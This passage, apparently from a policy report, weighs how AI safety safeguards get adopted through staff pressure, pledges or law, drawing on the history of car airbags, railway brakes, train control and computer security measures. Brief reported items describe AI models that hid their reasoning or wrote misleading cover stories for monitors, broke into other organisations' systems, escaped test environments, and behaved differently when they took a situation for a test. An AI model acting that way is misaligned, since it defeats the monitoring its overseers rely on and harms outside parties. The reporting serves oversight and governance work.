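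The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, who are among the most powerful people at the leading developers. Their request for outside help suggests that they did not expect to solve the problem through their own influence. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

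In another letter earlier in the year, about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, employees of competing companies supported Anthropic in a dispute with the US government. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on LessWrong, describes this as the best possible test of staff leverage, because the moral issue was simple, the opponent was clear and support came from more than one company. The government nevertheless designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract. The staff failed, but they were opposing a government as well as their own employers, which is harder than getting one company to run a monitor.

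A commenter on *AI safety has 12 months left* doubted that safety researchers had ever had any leverage. If companies fund safety work mainly to keep their best capabilities researchers happy, only those researchers can effectively threaten to quit. On this view, a safety team's influence depends on how many people outside it share its concerns.

Staff have organised, with some success, over issues other than the use of particular safety techniques. *What should you do next?*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that advises such employees, credits OpenAI's staff with winning clarifications and commitments about the company's political activities. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* notes that staff at Google DeepMind in London organised a union drive over military contracts. Union contracts could protect members from unfair dismissal and from losing shares they have not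 yet fully earned, so they would risk less by objecting to a decision.

### Models that staff considered unsafe to release

In November 2026 some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies could safely release the models they were building. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

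The problem is partly that techniques are missing, because wider monitoring will not catch plans that a model keeps out of its written reasoning. Governance sceptics can fairly cite the report as a reason to fund more research. But the employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and research cannot prevent executives from doing that.

One proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies. This would make misuse by outsiders harder, but the companies' own agents would still be working with valuable code and computing power. The models that broke into other organisations' systems that summer were internal ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The few people who run internal safeguards would become more important, and outsiders would find it harder to check their work.

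OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days after her article, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new frontier models. Its staff may have persuaded its leaders, or the leaders may have reached the same view from the same test results. Mills's sources were anonymous, and she does not say how many employees shared their doubts.

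### Who speaks and who stays silent

Outsiders hear more from safety researchers who leave than from those who stay. If 20 researchers at a company each get a safeguard adopted but aren't allowed to discuss it, while five others resign and explain why in public, outsiders hear about five failures and no successes. Even when a company announces a new safeguard, it rarely says who argued for it or what they gave up to get it.

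Failures can also stay hidden because safety researchers who leave a company often don't criticise it publicly. Shlegeris wrote in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* that he had talked to many people who left because their company was not cautious enough, and that most had not directly criticised it afterwards. In his experience, they left mainly because the work was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. Another commenter counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

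Hubinger and Marks's testimony is useful because they criticised the industry while keeping their jobs, though employees elsewhere may not feel as free to do so. Comparing what safety teams request with what they receive would provide better evidence. Outside evaluators could make that comparison if they got the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI offered in September.

### Whether to work at a frontier developer

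If insiders can get safeguards adopted, people who care about safety have a reason to join these companies. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists other benefits, including access to the most advanced models, large amounts of computing power, and an understanding of how the companies make decisions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

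*Several promising software engineers have asked me* takes the opposite view, predicting that most safety work at these companies will enable or excuse the building of ever more capable models without addressing the hard problems. It argues that refusing to work on capabilities does not help, because the safety work itself keeps the company going. Training on human feedback supports both sides. It is the clearest example of a safety team's technique succeeding, but it also helped make ChatGPT a product that set off a commercial race.

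How much good a safety researcher does inside an AI company may depend on the company and the job. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, which draws on three surveys of people with relevant expertise, concludes that such a role is some people's best option but that some roles might be extremely harmful. Shlegeris usually advises safety researchers against leaving a company that has very few of them. He wrote in 2025 that many people at Anthropic would try to implement reasonable techniques anyway, and that one more would therefore add much less. By this reasoning, a safety researcher could do the most good at the companies with the worst grades on the scorecards, if those companies would hire them and let them work.

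Inside information may be a weaker reason to join an AI company than it seems. In a May 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog, Shlegeris guessed that an employee's private knowledge would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He is unusually well connected, so other people might gain more.

Joining an AI company also gives researchers a financial interest in its growth. If a risk evaluator holds $2 million in shares, and reporting that a new model is unsafe would lower the share price by 10 percent, the report would cost the evaluator $200,000. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting shares. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, and had acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes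 paying evaluators in cash, which a company could do without a law or a new technique. They would then lose nothing when the share price fell, although a manager who disliked their findings could still hold back their next promotion.

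## How safety technology spread in cars and on railways

Some car safety devices were in nearly every new car before a federal rule took effect, some spread largely because of a rule, and a few spread without one. People who want AI laws often cite a simpler history, in which carmakers left out seat belts and airbags until governments required them. If AI developers behave that way, a new safety technique will do little good until a law requires it.

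The best figures on cars come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated that these technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. He started with the actual deaths and calculated how many more people would have died without each technology. For example, if 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags, about 510 would have died without the airbags, about 879 without the belts as well, and about 1,000 if the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960.

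In the table below, the shares of new cars and the 2012 figures for lives saved come from Kahane. The other estimates come from federal agencies. A dash means no good estimate exists.

| Technology | In use from | Cost | Share before the mandate | What led to the mandate | Share afterwards | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front seat belts | 1956 | Low | Nearly all new cars by 1965 | State laws from 1961, then a federal rule in 1968 | All new cars | 15,485 in 2012 (all belts) |
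| Frontal airbags | 1972 | About $320 (1984 estimate) | 3% of new cars in 1989, 33% in 1991 | Low belt use; a 1984 rule and a 1991 law | All new cars by 1997 | 2,930 in 2012 |
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | About $111 if the car has antilock brakes | 20% of new cars and 49% of new light trucks in 2007 | A 2005 law aimed at rollovers | All by 2012 | 1,362 in 2012 |
| Reversing cameras | Early 2000s | $43 to $142 | 73% expected by 2018 without a rule | A two-year-old's death in 2002, then a 2008 law | All from May 2018 | 58 to 69 a year once every vehicle has one |
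| Automatic railway couplers | 1873 | – | A minority of freight cars in 1893 | Deaths of railway workers; an 1893 law | Nearly all by 1900 | – |
| Air brakes on long freight trains | 1887 | – | A minority of freight cars in 1893 | The same law | Most by the early 1900s | – |
| Positive train control | About 2000 | About $10 billion in total | A few lines in 2008 | A collision in 2008 | All required lines by the end of 2020 | About 6 a year |

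### Belts that few people wore

Ford and Chrysler began offering lap belts as an option in 1956. The share of new cars with front lap belts rose from 20 percent in 1960 to almost 100 percent in 1965, three years before the federal rule took effect. But carmakers were partly responding to state laws. Wisconsin required belts in new cars from 1961, and by 1964 about half the states had laws on belts or their anchor points. A company that sells the same car in every state may find it simplest to meet the strictest law everywhere.

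Most people did not wear the seat belts in their cars, and belt use fell from 19 percent in 1976 to 11 percent around 1980. In *Auto Safety Regulation*, Arnould and Grabowski (1981) treated this as a possible market failure and examined two explanations: people had poor information about the risk, and others bore part of the cost of their injuries.

The government first tried an engineering solution. From September 1973 it required new cars without automatic protection to have a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Many owners disconnected the wires, and Congress soon ended the requirement.

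Laws aimed at drivers worked much better. New York's took effect in December 1984, and 28 other states followed by 1987. Over those three years, belt use rose from 14 to 42 percent. The number of lives saved each year by all vehicle safety technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mostly because millions of people started wearing belts that had been in their cars for years. Publicity campaigns and stricter enforcement helped raise belt use further, to 86 percent in 2012. According to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, belts account for more than 330,000 of the lives saved since 1960, over half the total.

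Counting the cars with belts would not have revealed this problem. Similarly, a law that only required AI developers to own a monitor would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

### The long fight over airbags

NHTSA announced in 1969 that it was considering an airbag requirement, and first set a deadline of January 1972. It then postponed or cancelled the requirement several times. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags to the public in the mid-1970s, far fewer than it had planned, and then stopped. From 1976 to 1983, no carmaker offered airbags in new cars in the US.

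*The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles 2004) describes why carmakers resisted airbags. They worried about the cost, about lawsuits if an airbag failed or went off by accident, and about whether buyers would accept them. They also thought they could beat the regulation. In 1983 the Supreme Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost", and overturned the government's decision to drop the requirement.

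In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, issued a rule requiring protection that works without any action by the driver. It applied to 10 percent of cars from the 1987 model year, and the share rose in steps to 100 percent in 1990. Carmakers could comply with airbags or with belts that fasten automatically. Her department put the extra cost at about $320 for airbags and $40 for automatic belts. To encourage airbags, the rule gave extra credit for cars that had them.

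Dole also said she would withdraw the rule if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers therefore had a financial reason to support such laws, and they campaigned for them alongside NHTSA and safety groups. Too few states passed qualifying laws, so the rule stayed in force. But belts save far more lives than airbags, so the threat of an airbag rule may have done more good by spreading belt laws than by spreading airbags.

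At first carmakers mostly chose the cheap option, automatic belts, which were in more than 90 percent of the cars with automatic protection in the 1987 and 1988 model years. Buyers found these belts awkward, and in mid-1988 Chrysler announced that it would switch to airbags. In March 1990 two Chryslers collided in Virginia at a combined speed of 70 miles per hour. Both drivers walked away with minor injuries, although one had not been wearing a belt. It was the first recorded crash in which airbags protected both drivers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*.

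In December 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory, with deadlines starting in September 1996. Carmakers finished early. Almost every new car had at least a driver's airbag in the 1995 model year, and every new car had two by 1997.

The cost of airbags fell sharply as production grew, and the requirement had little or no effect on sales. Abeles found that the industry had tended to overestimate what airbags would cost, sometimes deliberately, by assuming that it would make only a few. Government agencies and safety campaigners had often underestimated the cost. Estimates of the alignment tax deserve the same suspicion when they come from companies that would bear it or from people who want to impose it.

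### Whether the law or the market spread airbags

Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, argued that carmakers offered airbags because buyers were willing to pay for them, and that buyers became more willing as they heard about real crashes from friends and the media. On this view, the law mostly followed what the market was already doing.

Other evidence supports part of this argument. In the surveys Abeles cites, fewer than 10 percent of buyers in the 1980s called safety the most important quality in a car, compared with about a third in the late 1990s. Carmakers were also competing to offer airbags before Congress acted. In the 1990 model year, American companies had them in a third of their cars and Japanese companies in only 6 percent. By 1992 the Japanese companies were ahead, with 54 percent against 49.5 percent. The 1991 law probably made little difference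 to how fast airbags spread, though it ensured that every buyer got one.

The 1984 rule is harder to dismiss. It covered cars but not light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans), which did not face a similar rule until September 1994, the start of the 1995 model year. The same companies made both kinds of vehicle, so light trucks give some idea of what would have happened to cars without the rule. Kahane's figures for the share of new vehicles with at least a driver's airbag are:

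| Model year | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 3% | 0% |
| 1990 | 26% | 0% |
| 1991 | 33% | 0% |
| 1992 | 51% | 13% |
| 1993 | 63% | 19% |
| 1994 | 84% | 32% |
| 1995 | Nearly 100% | 83% |
| 1996 | Nearly 100% | 97% |

Airbag use increased sharply in cars in 1990, the year the rule applied to all of them, while light trucks had no airbags. It increased sharply in light trucks in 1995, when the later rule began to apply. If demand alone had caused both increases, they should have come closer together. The comparison is imperfect, because truck buyers may have cared less about airbags. Demand also seems to have been strong by the time the truck rule began to apply, because carmakers moved faster than its September 1997 deadline required.

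The two explanations are compatible, because buyers learned the value of airbags from crashes involving cars that had them, and few cars would have had them without the rule. The government also helped by buying 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags around 1985, when almost no other carmaker was selling cars with airbags.

Stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, also spread sooner in light trucks than in cars. NHTSA issued a rule requiring it in 2007 and began to phase the rule in with the 2009 model year. By 2008, 62 percent of new light trucks, which roll over more easily, already had the system, compared with only 30 percent of new cars. The share of cars jumped from 36 to 75 percent between 2009 and 2010. Adoption seems to have depended more on the market in trucks and more on the rule in cars, but carmakers knew from 2007 that the rule was coming, so it may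 also explain some of the earlier growth.

NHTSA itself estimated that 73 percent of new vehicles would have reversing cameras by 2018 even without a rule requiring them. If that was right, the rule added cameras to about a quarter of new vehicles, and crediting it with all the lives that cameras save would overstate its effect roughly fourfold.

In each of these cases, by the time the law required the device, it already worked, its cost was falling and some buyers wanted it. Legislators find it easier to require a device under those conditions, but such a device might have become universal anyway. Its spread after a law therefore does not show that the law was the cause without a comparison such as the one between cars and trucks.

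### Brakes and couplers on the railways

Railway workers in the nineteenth century joined freight cars by standing between them and guiding a metal link into place. In the year to June 1893, this work killed 433 of them and injured more than 11,000. They also had to climb along the tops of moving trains to work the brakes by hand.

Safer equipment existed by 1873, when Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler. George Westinghouse had patented his first air brake in 1869. Railways put air brakes on most of their passenger trains within about a decade but on few of their freight trains, partly because the brakes did not yet work well on long freight trains. In trials in 1886, they stopped the front cars so much earlier than the rear ones that the cars slammed into each other. Westinghouse did not solve this problem until 1887.

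The railways also had less to lose from accidents to workers than from accidents to passengers. A passenger wreck scared off customers, while the courts often held that injured workers had accepted the dangers of the job. If railways adopted safety technology to protect their own interests, we would expect them to do more to protect passengers than workers.

Some railway safety equipment also had to match from one car to the next. An automatic coupler works properly only if the next car has a compatible one, and an air brake needs an unbroken hose along the train. Railways constantly exchanged freight cars, so the first to convert its cars would have paid the full cost and received little of the benefit. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 solved this problem by requiring all of them to convert. It also stopped railways from arguing that a worker injured by unlawful equipment had accepted the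 risk. The government extended the original 1898 deadline, and by 1900 nearly all cars had automatic couplers.

An AI company's internal safeguards do not have to match those of its rivals, but a developer that slows down alone is in a similar position to the first railway to convert to new safety equipment.

### Positive train control

Positive train control stops or slows a train automatically if its driver misses a red signal or takes a curve too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, began calling for such technology after two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. In 1990 the board put it on its first list of most wanted safety improvements.

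Eighteen years later, only a few lines had such a system, including parts of Amtrak's route between Washington and Boston. Railways had little commercial reason to install one, because passengers do not choose a train by its signalling and freight customers care more about price and delivery times. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates the industry, had also concluded that the safety benefits would not cover the costs.

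On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Five weeks later, a law took effect that required positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or the most toxic chemicals. It gave the railways until the end of 2015 to install it.

The railways missed the deadline. They needed radio frequencies, permission to put up thousands of antennas, and equipment that would work on every company's tracks. As the date approached, they warned that they would have to stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals to avoid breaking the law. Congress gave them until 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. Before the system was in place, trains took curves too fast in Philadelphia in 2015, killing eight people, and at DuPont, Washington,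 in 2017, killing three. The NTSB concluded that the system would have prevented both accidents. By the end of December 2020, the system was running on all 57,536 required route miles.

Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a mandate spreading a technology. Demand was not rising, and nothing suggests that the railways would have installed it across their networks by 2020 without the law.

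It is much less clear that the law was a good one. In 2010 the regulator estimated the cost over 20 years at $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion, and the safety benefits at less than $700 million. The NTSB counted 154 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented. Those accidents killed just over 300 people, or about six a year. If the system costs $10 billion and saves six lives a year for 20 years, it costs about $83 million per life saved, leaving aside the injuries and damage it prevents. The Department of Transportation then valued a life at about $6 million when it judged other measures.

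A count of past deaths can understate the value of preventing rare disasters, since a train that spilled chlorine in a city might kill more people than all 154 accidents together. Still, Congress acted in response to a vivid accident rather than a comparison of ways to save lives on railways. An AI accident could likewise lead to a law, which might require whatever would have prevented that accident even if the same money would reduce other risks more.

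### Crash ratings

NHTSA has published crash test results for new cars since 1979. Its original test drove a car into a barrier at 35 miles per hour with belted dummies inside. No law required cars to do well in the test, but carmakers changed their designs. Kahane estimates that the share of new cars with improvements related to the test rose from 24 percent in the 1982 model year to 97 percent in 1986.

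Two later improvements to seat belts spread without being required. Pretensioners pull the belt tight at the start of a crash, and load limiters let it give slightly before it can crush the chest. NHTSA listed the models that had them in its brochures for buyers, and cars that added them usually did better in its tests. The share of new cars with both rose from 1 percent in 1997 to almost 100 percent in 2006. Stability control, which was required, spread more slowly, taking 12 years to go from 5 percent of new cars to all of them.

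There was no unrated group of cars for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of this the ratings caused. Mercedes-Benz had introduced pretensioners in 1981, long before the brochures, and other companies might have copied them anyway. These devices are also fairly cheap and do not make a car less pleasant to drive, so they are among the techniques with a low tax.

Crash ratings have an advantage over the AI scorecards, which mostly record what companies disclose. Testers crash the car, so a carmaker can't improve its rating by publishing a better policy. Outside evaluators with access to AI models could produce something closer to a crash rating if their tests predicted real accidents as well as crash tests do.

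### The voluntary pledge on automatic braking

The strongest evidence that an industry can act without a mandate is a promise that 20 carmakers made in 2016. They agreed to put automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a crash is imminent, in at least 95 percent of their new US vehicles. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, brokered the deal. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that the companies had met both deadlines.

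AI companies have kept the promises they made in Seoul less well than carmakers kept theirs. The carmakers' promise had a numerical target and a deadline, and anyone could check it by looking at the cars. It also applied to nearly the whole market at once, so no company had to fear that its rivals would save money by leaving out the brakes.

But the standard was low. In tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour, a system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 miles per hour in one test or 5 in both. It did not have to prevent the crash or detect pedestrians. Many current systems do far better, partly because IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and a harder test with other vehicles in 2024. The ratings gave carmakers a reason to keep improving their systems after they had met the pledge.

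In 2024 NHTSA issued a much stricter rule, which requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The original deadline for large carmakers was September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving it to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and early tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in poor light. The public has 60 days to comment, so the later date is not yet final.

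The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. It objected that the government is also fast-tracking driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

The pledge got basic automatic braking into most new cars six years before even the rule's original deadline. A governance sceptic can fairly cite this, along with the delays to the airbag, coupler and train control requirements. However, the rule requires more than carmakers promised or have yet achieved. It is also partly meant to protect pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys.

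### When a required device disappoints

A federal standard that took effect in 1968 required locks to keep the folding front seats of two-door cars upright in a crash. Carmakers installed them by the deadline. NHTSA evaluated the locks in 1987 and found no measurable effect on deaths or injuries. In every one of its tests at 26.5 miles per hour, a dummy in the back seat broke the lock or tore the whole front seat loose.

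Airbags reduce a car driver's risk of death by about 12 percent. NHTSA predicted in the 1970s that they would save 9,000 people a year, but they saved 2,930 in 2012. Early airbags also endangered children, because they inflated with great force. Kahane's best estimate is that they caused a net 188 additional deaths among child passengers between 1993 and 2012. NHTSA had contributed to the problem by requiring cars to protect an unbelted adult dummy in a 30-mile-per-hour crash test. It relaxed the test in 1997 so that carmakers could use gentler airbags.

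Drivers can also respond to a safer car by driving less carefully. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. This does not directly contradict the 12 percent figure, because part of the evidence for that figure compares a driver who had an airbag with a passenger who did not, in the same crash. That comparison shows how well airbags protect people in a crash, but it can't detect whether drivers with airbags crash more often. AI developers might respond to safety techniques in a similar way, as they do in Gan's race model.

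Winston and colleagues also found that cautious drivers got the new devices first. The drivers who most needed them got them later, which is a reason to require a device even when it is spreading through the market. Likewise, if AI safety techniques are voluntary, the least careful developers may adopt them last or never.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Carmakers can sell safety because someone who pays for an airbag is protecting their own life, but most of the people whom a misaligned AI might harm are not the developer's customers. Freight brakes, couplers and positive train control are better comparisons in this respect, because they protected workers and passengers who had little influence over what the railway bought. Voluntary adoption was also slowest in these cases. Computer security is an even closer comparison, because a careless company can endanger many others.

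Car crashes are frequent enough to count, but measuring a small improvement still takes a lot of data. To estimate the benefit of pretensioners and load limiters, NHTSA compared 16,642 vehicles that had both devices with 27,389 that had neither, all from crashes in which someone in the front seat had died. It found that the devices cut a belted person's risk of death by 12.8 percent, with an uncertainty range of 2.6 to 23 percent. No one can run such a study on AI catastrophes, and by the time there had been enough of them to study, it would be far too late. Researchers could count smaller failures, such as agents breaking out of their test environments, but they would have to guess how well a safeguard against those failures would prevent a disaster.

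Regulators could also test a finished car. It behaves the same way in a laboratory as on the road, and the next thousand cars from the factory will behave like it. An AI model may act differently if it identifies a situation as a test, and that identification can be wrong, as it was with Claude Mythos 5. Developers also change their models every few months, whereas NHTSA could spend years on a standard without cars changing fundamentally.

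Anyone relying on legislation may have to wait decades for a safety technology to spread. Every new car had two airbags 28 years after NHTSA's first announcement about them, and the train control network was complete 51 years after the Darien collision. Part of the delay came from the hardware. In 2012 every new car had stability control, but only 20 percent of the cars on the road did, because people keep their old cars for years. An AI developer can extend a monitor to more of its models much faster, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

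## How security measures spread in computing

A badly protected computer can endanger people besides its owner, because criminals use hijacked machines to attack others. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do.

### Who guards the system and who pays

Anderson began with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there became careless. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the theory of own stake. Anderson later described the general problem in *The Threat* as one where "Alice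 guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure".

Sometimes a security failure harms only strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed making network operators bear the cost of attacks that came from their networks. The operators could then press their customers to install protection, or supply it themselves.

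Buyers can't reward a product for being secure if they can't tell whether it is. Anderson illustrates this with a market of 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends more on security has the same trouble charging for it.

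Independent certification could solve this problem, but under the main international scheme the seller pays the evaluator and can choose the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. AI developers that hire their own outside evaluators could also choose lenient ones.

Software companies also gained by releasing early. The more people use an operating system, the more programs other companies write for it, which attracts still more users. The first company to get ahead may keep the market, so Anderson considered it perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security would also have made work harder for the outside programmers the company needed.

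These forces left a few companies dominant, with customers who could not easily switch. That dominance had rewarded insecure products, but it later let the same companies impose security measures on millions of people.

### Multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. It costs little, yet few people used it while it was optional. A Google engineer said in early 2018 that fewer than 10 percent of active Google accounts had it. In 2022, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*, 16.5 percent of active users had it on GitHub, the largest website for sharing program code, and 6.44 percent had it on npm, GitHub's library of reusable code.

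Microsoft published the most informative figures in November 2023, because it had changed the price and the default setting for its business customers at different times:

| Date | What had changed | Business users with multi-factor login |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Microsoft had promoted it as an option | 0.7% |
| About 2019 | It had been free for a year | 1.8% |
| After 2019 | It was on by default for new customers | More than 25% |
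| 2023 | It was also on by default for many existing customers | Just over 37% |

Making multi-factor authentication free raised use by 1.1 percentage points in a year. At that rate, universal use would have taken about another 90 years. Turning it on by default raised use far more, although the pandemic also contributed by changing how people worked. By 2023, the default settings accounted for more than half of all multi-factor use among these customers. More than 80 percent of new customers left the settings on, as did more than 94 percent of the existing customers who received them. Few of these organisations, then, had left the protection off because they objected to it.

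Weinert (2022), who ran identity security at Microsoft, writes in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that many companies neglected the feature because they had no security experts, and often no IT staff, to act on the advice. Many did not know the feature existed.

Some companies went further and made multi-factor login compulsory. Microsoft did this for personal accounts in 2013, giving each new account 60 days to comply. Microsoft reports that account hacking fell by more than 80 percent. It also reports that customer retention improved by more than 5 percent, partly because people could recover lost accounts more easily, although teams inside the company had expected users to hate the requirement. Microsoft extended the requirement to business customers much later, and by March 2025 it was enforcing it for everyone who signed in to the control panel of its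 cloud service, Azure (Microsoft, 2025).

GitHub began requiring two-factor authentication in March 2023, starting with the people whose accounts could do the most damage if compromised. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95 percent of the contributors who received the requirement that year enrolled. Use among all active contributors rose by only 54 percent, because GitHub had not yet asked everyone. From a starting point of 16.5 percent, that would be a rise to about 25 percent. GitHub had also redesigned the enrolment process, and requests for help with multi-factor login fell by a third.

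Google turned on two-step verification for more than 150 million people, and compromised accounts fell by 50 percent, according to Google's *Making you safer with 2SV*. TechTarget asked for details of that figure but got no reply. It also noted that most users could turn the feature off. All these results come from companies reporting on their own success, and some compare groups that differ in other ways. For example, Microsoft's business customers with the default settings have 80 percent fewer break-ins, but they also tend to be smaller and simpler organisations.

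No law made these companies require multi-factor login. GitHub had its own reason to do so, because attackers had taken over npm packages through accounts without it, and a compromised package can infect everyone who uses it. The companies also risked little, since a business that relies on Microsoft's software is unlikely to leave over an extra login step.

### Web encryption and signed domain names

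Encryption stops other people on a network from reading or altering the web pages someone visits. A website needs a digital certificate to offer it, and for years most owners had to buy one and install it by hand. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that Mozilla and other organisations sponsor, opened a service that issues certificates free and automatically. Browser makers also put pressure on website owners to use encryption. Google's search engine had slightly favoured encrypted sites since 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

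The encrypted share of page loads in Firefox rose from about 40 percent in late 2015 to about 80 percent in early 2020. The US government required encryption on its own websites, but no general law required it of everyone else. The free certificates and the browser warnings arrived within a few years of each other, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Microsoft's experience suggests that the lower price alone would have had less effect. However, Let's Encrypt also removed most of the labour, which Microsoft's price cut did not.

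Another advantage of the warnings was that a browser can tell immediately whether a site uses encryption, so Chrome did not need inspections or reports from site owners.

Signed domain names have spread far more slowly. The domain name system translates a name such as example.org into a numerical address. An attacker who forges this address can send visitors to a fake site, so engineers designed DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that exposes forgeries. But a signature protects only visitors whose internet provider checks it, and a provider gains nothing by checking names that nobody has signed. An owner who makes a mistake with the signature can also make the site unreachable for visitors whose provider checks it.

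The operators of the system's top level began signing it in 2010. Seven years later, owners had signed only about 1 percent of .com names. About half of Dutch (.nl) and Swedish (.se) names were signed, largely because the organisations that manage them gave a discount on signed names. Companies that sell domain names could get the discount on many names at once by signing them for their customers. This small incentive was enough to overcome a problem like the one that delayed automatic couplers on the railways.

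### Memory-safe programming languages

In older programming languages such as C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers can exploit this to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Google and Microsoft have each traced about 70 percent of the serious flaws in major products to such mistakes.

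Google started writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. It reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The switch also saved work. In 2025 Google said its engineers withdrew changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++, and spent less time reviewing them.

This is the security equivalent of an alignment windfall. Google had to find and fix Android's flaws and distribute the patches itself, so it kept much of the benefit of preventing flaws. A company that sells a cheap internet-connected camera and never updates it would save much less by switching languages. Even Google's savings came from using the new language for new code, since rewriting millions of lines that already work is expensive and can introduce errors.

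### Patching deadlines for US agencies

The closest thing to a controlled test of a security mandate comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Since November 2021, CISA has kept a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are exploiting. A directive required civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, most often three weeks. Other organisations could read the catalogue but did not have to act on it.

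*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compared how often federal agencies and other organisations fixed the listed flaws by the deadline. It covered more than a million organisations, using data from Edwards's employer, Bitsight, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems. Federal agencies fixed 63 percent more of the flaws on time than other organisations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For the most severe flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6 percent on time and other organisations fixed 34.2 percent.

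The groups differed in more than their deadlines. Large organisations fix flaws faster than small ones, and many federal agencies are large. Edwards did not report how fast the agencies had been before the catalogue existed, and an earlier directive had already set deadlines for their internet-facing systems. His scans detected only about a fifth of the listed flaws, all of them visible from the internet. State and local governments seem to patch slowly, however, so being public bodies does not by itself explain the agencies' speed. The comparison may understate what CISA achieved, because the catalogue probably helped other organisations decide what to fix first. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cautions that there is little data on how such mandates change behaviour.

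Even if the mandate caused the whole difference, it would be a modest success, because agencies missed the deadline for almost half of the most urgent flaws. They had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that they faced no penalty for being late.

In June, CISA (2026) replaced the directive with one that lets agencies defer fixing all but the most dangerous flaws. Agencies must fix the worst within three days but can leave the least urgent until the system's next major upgrade.

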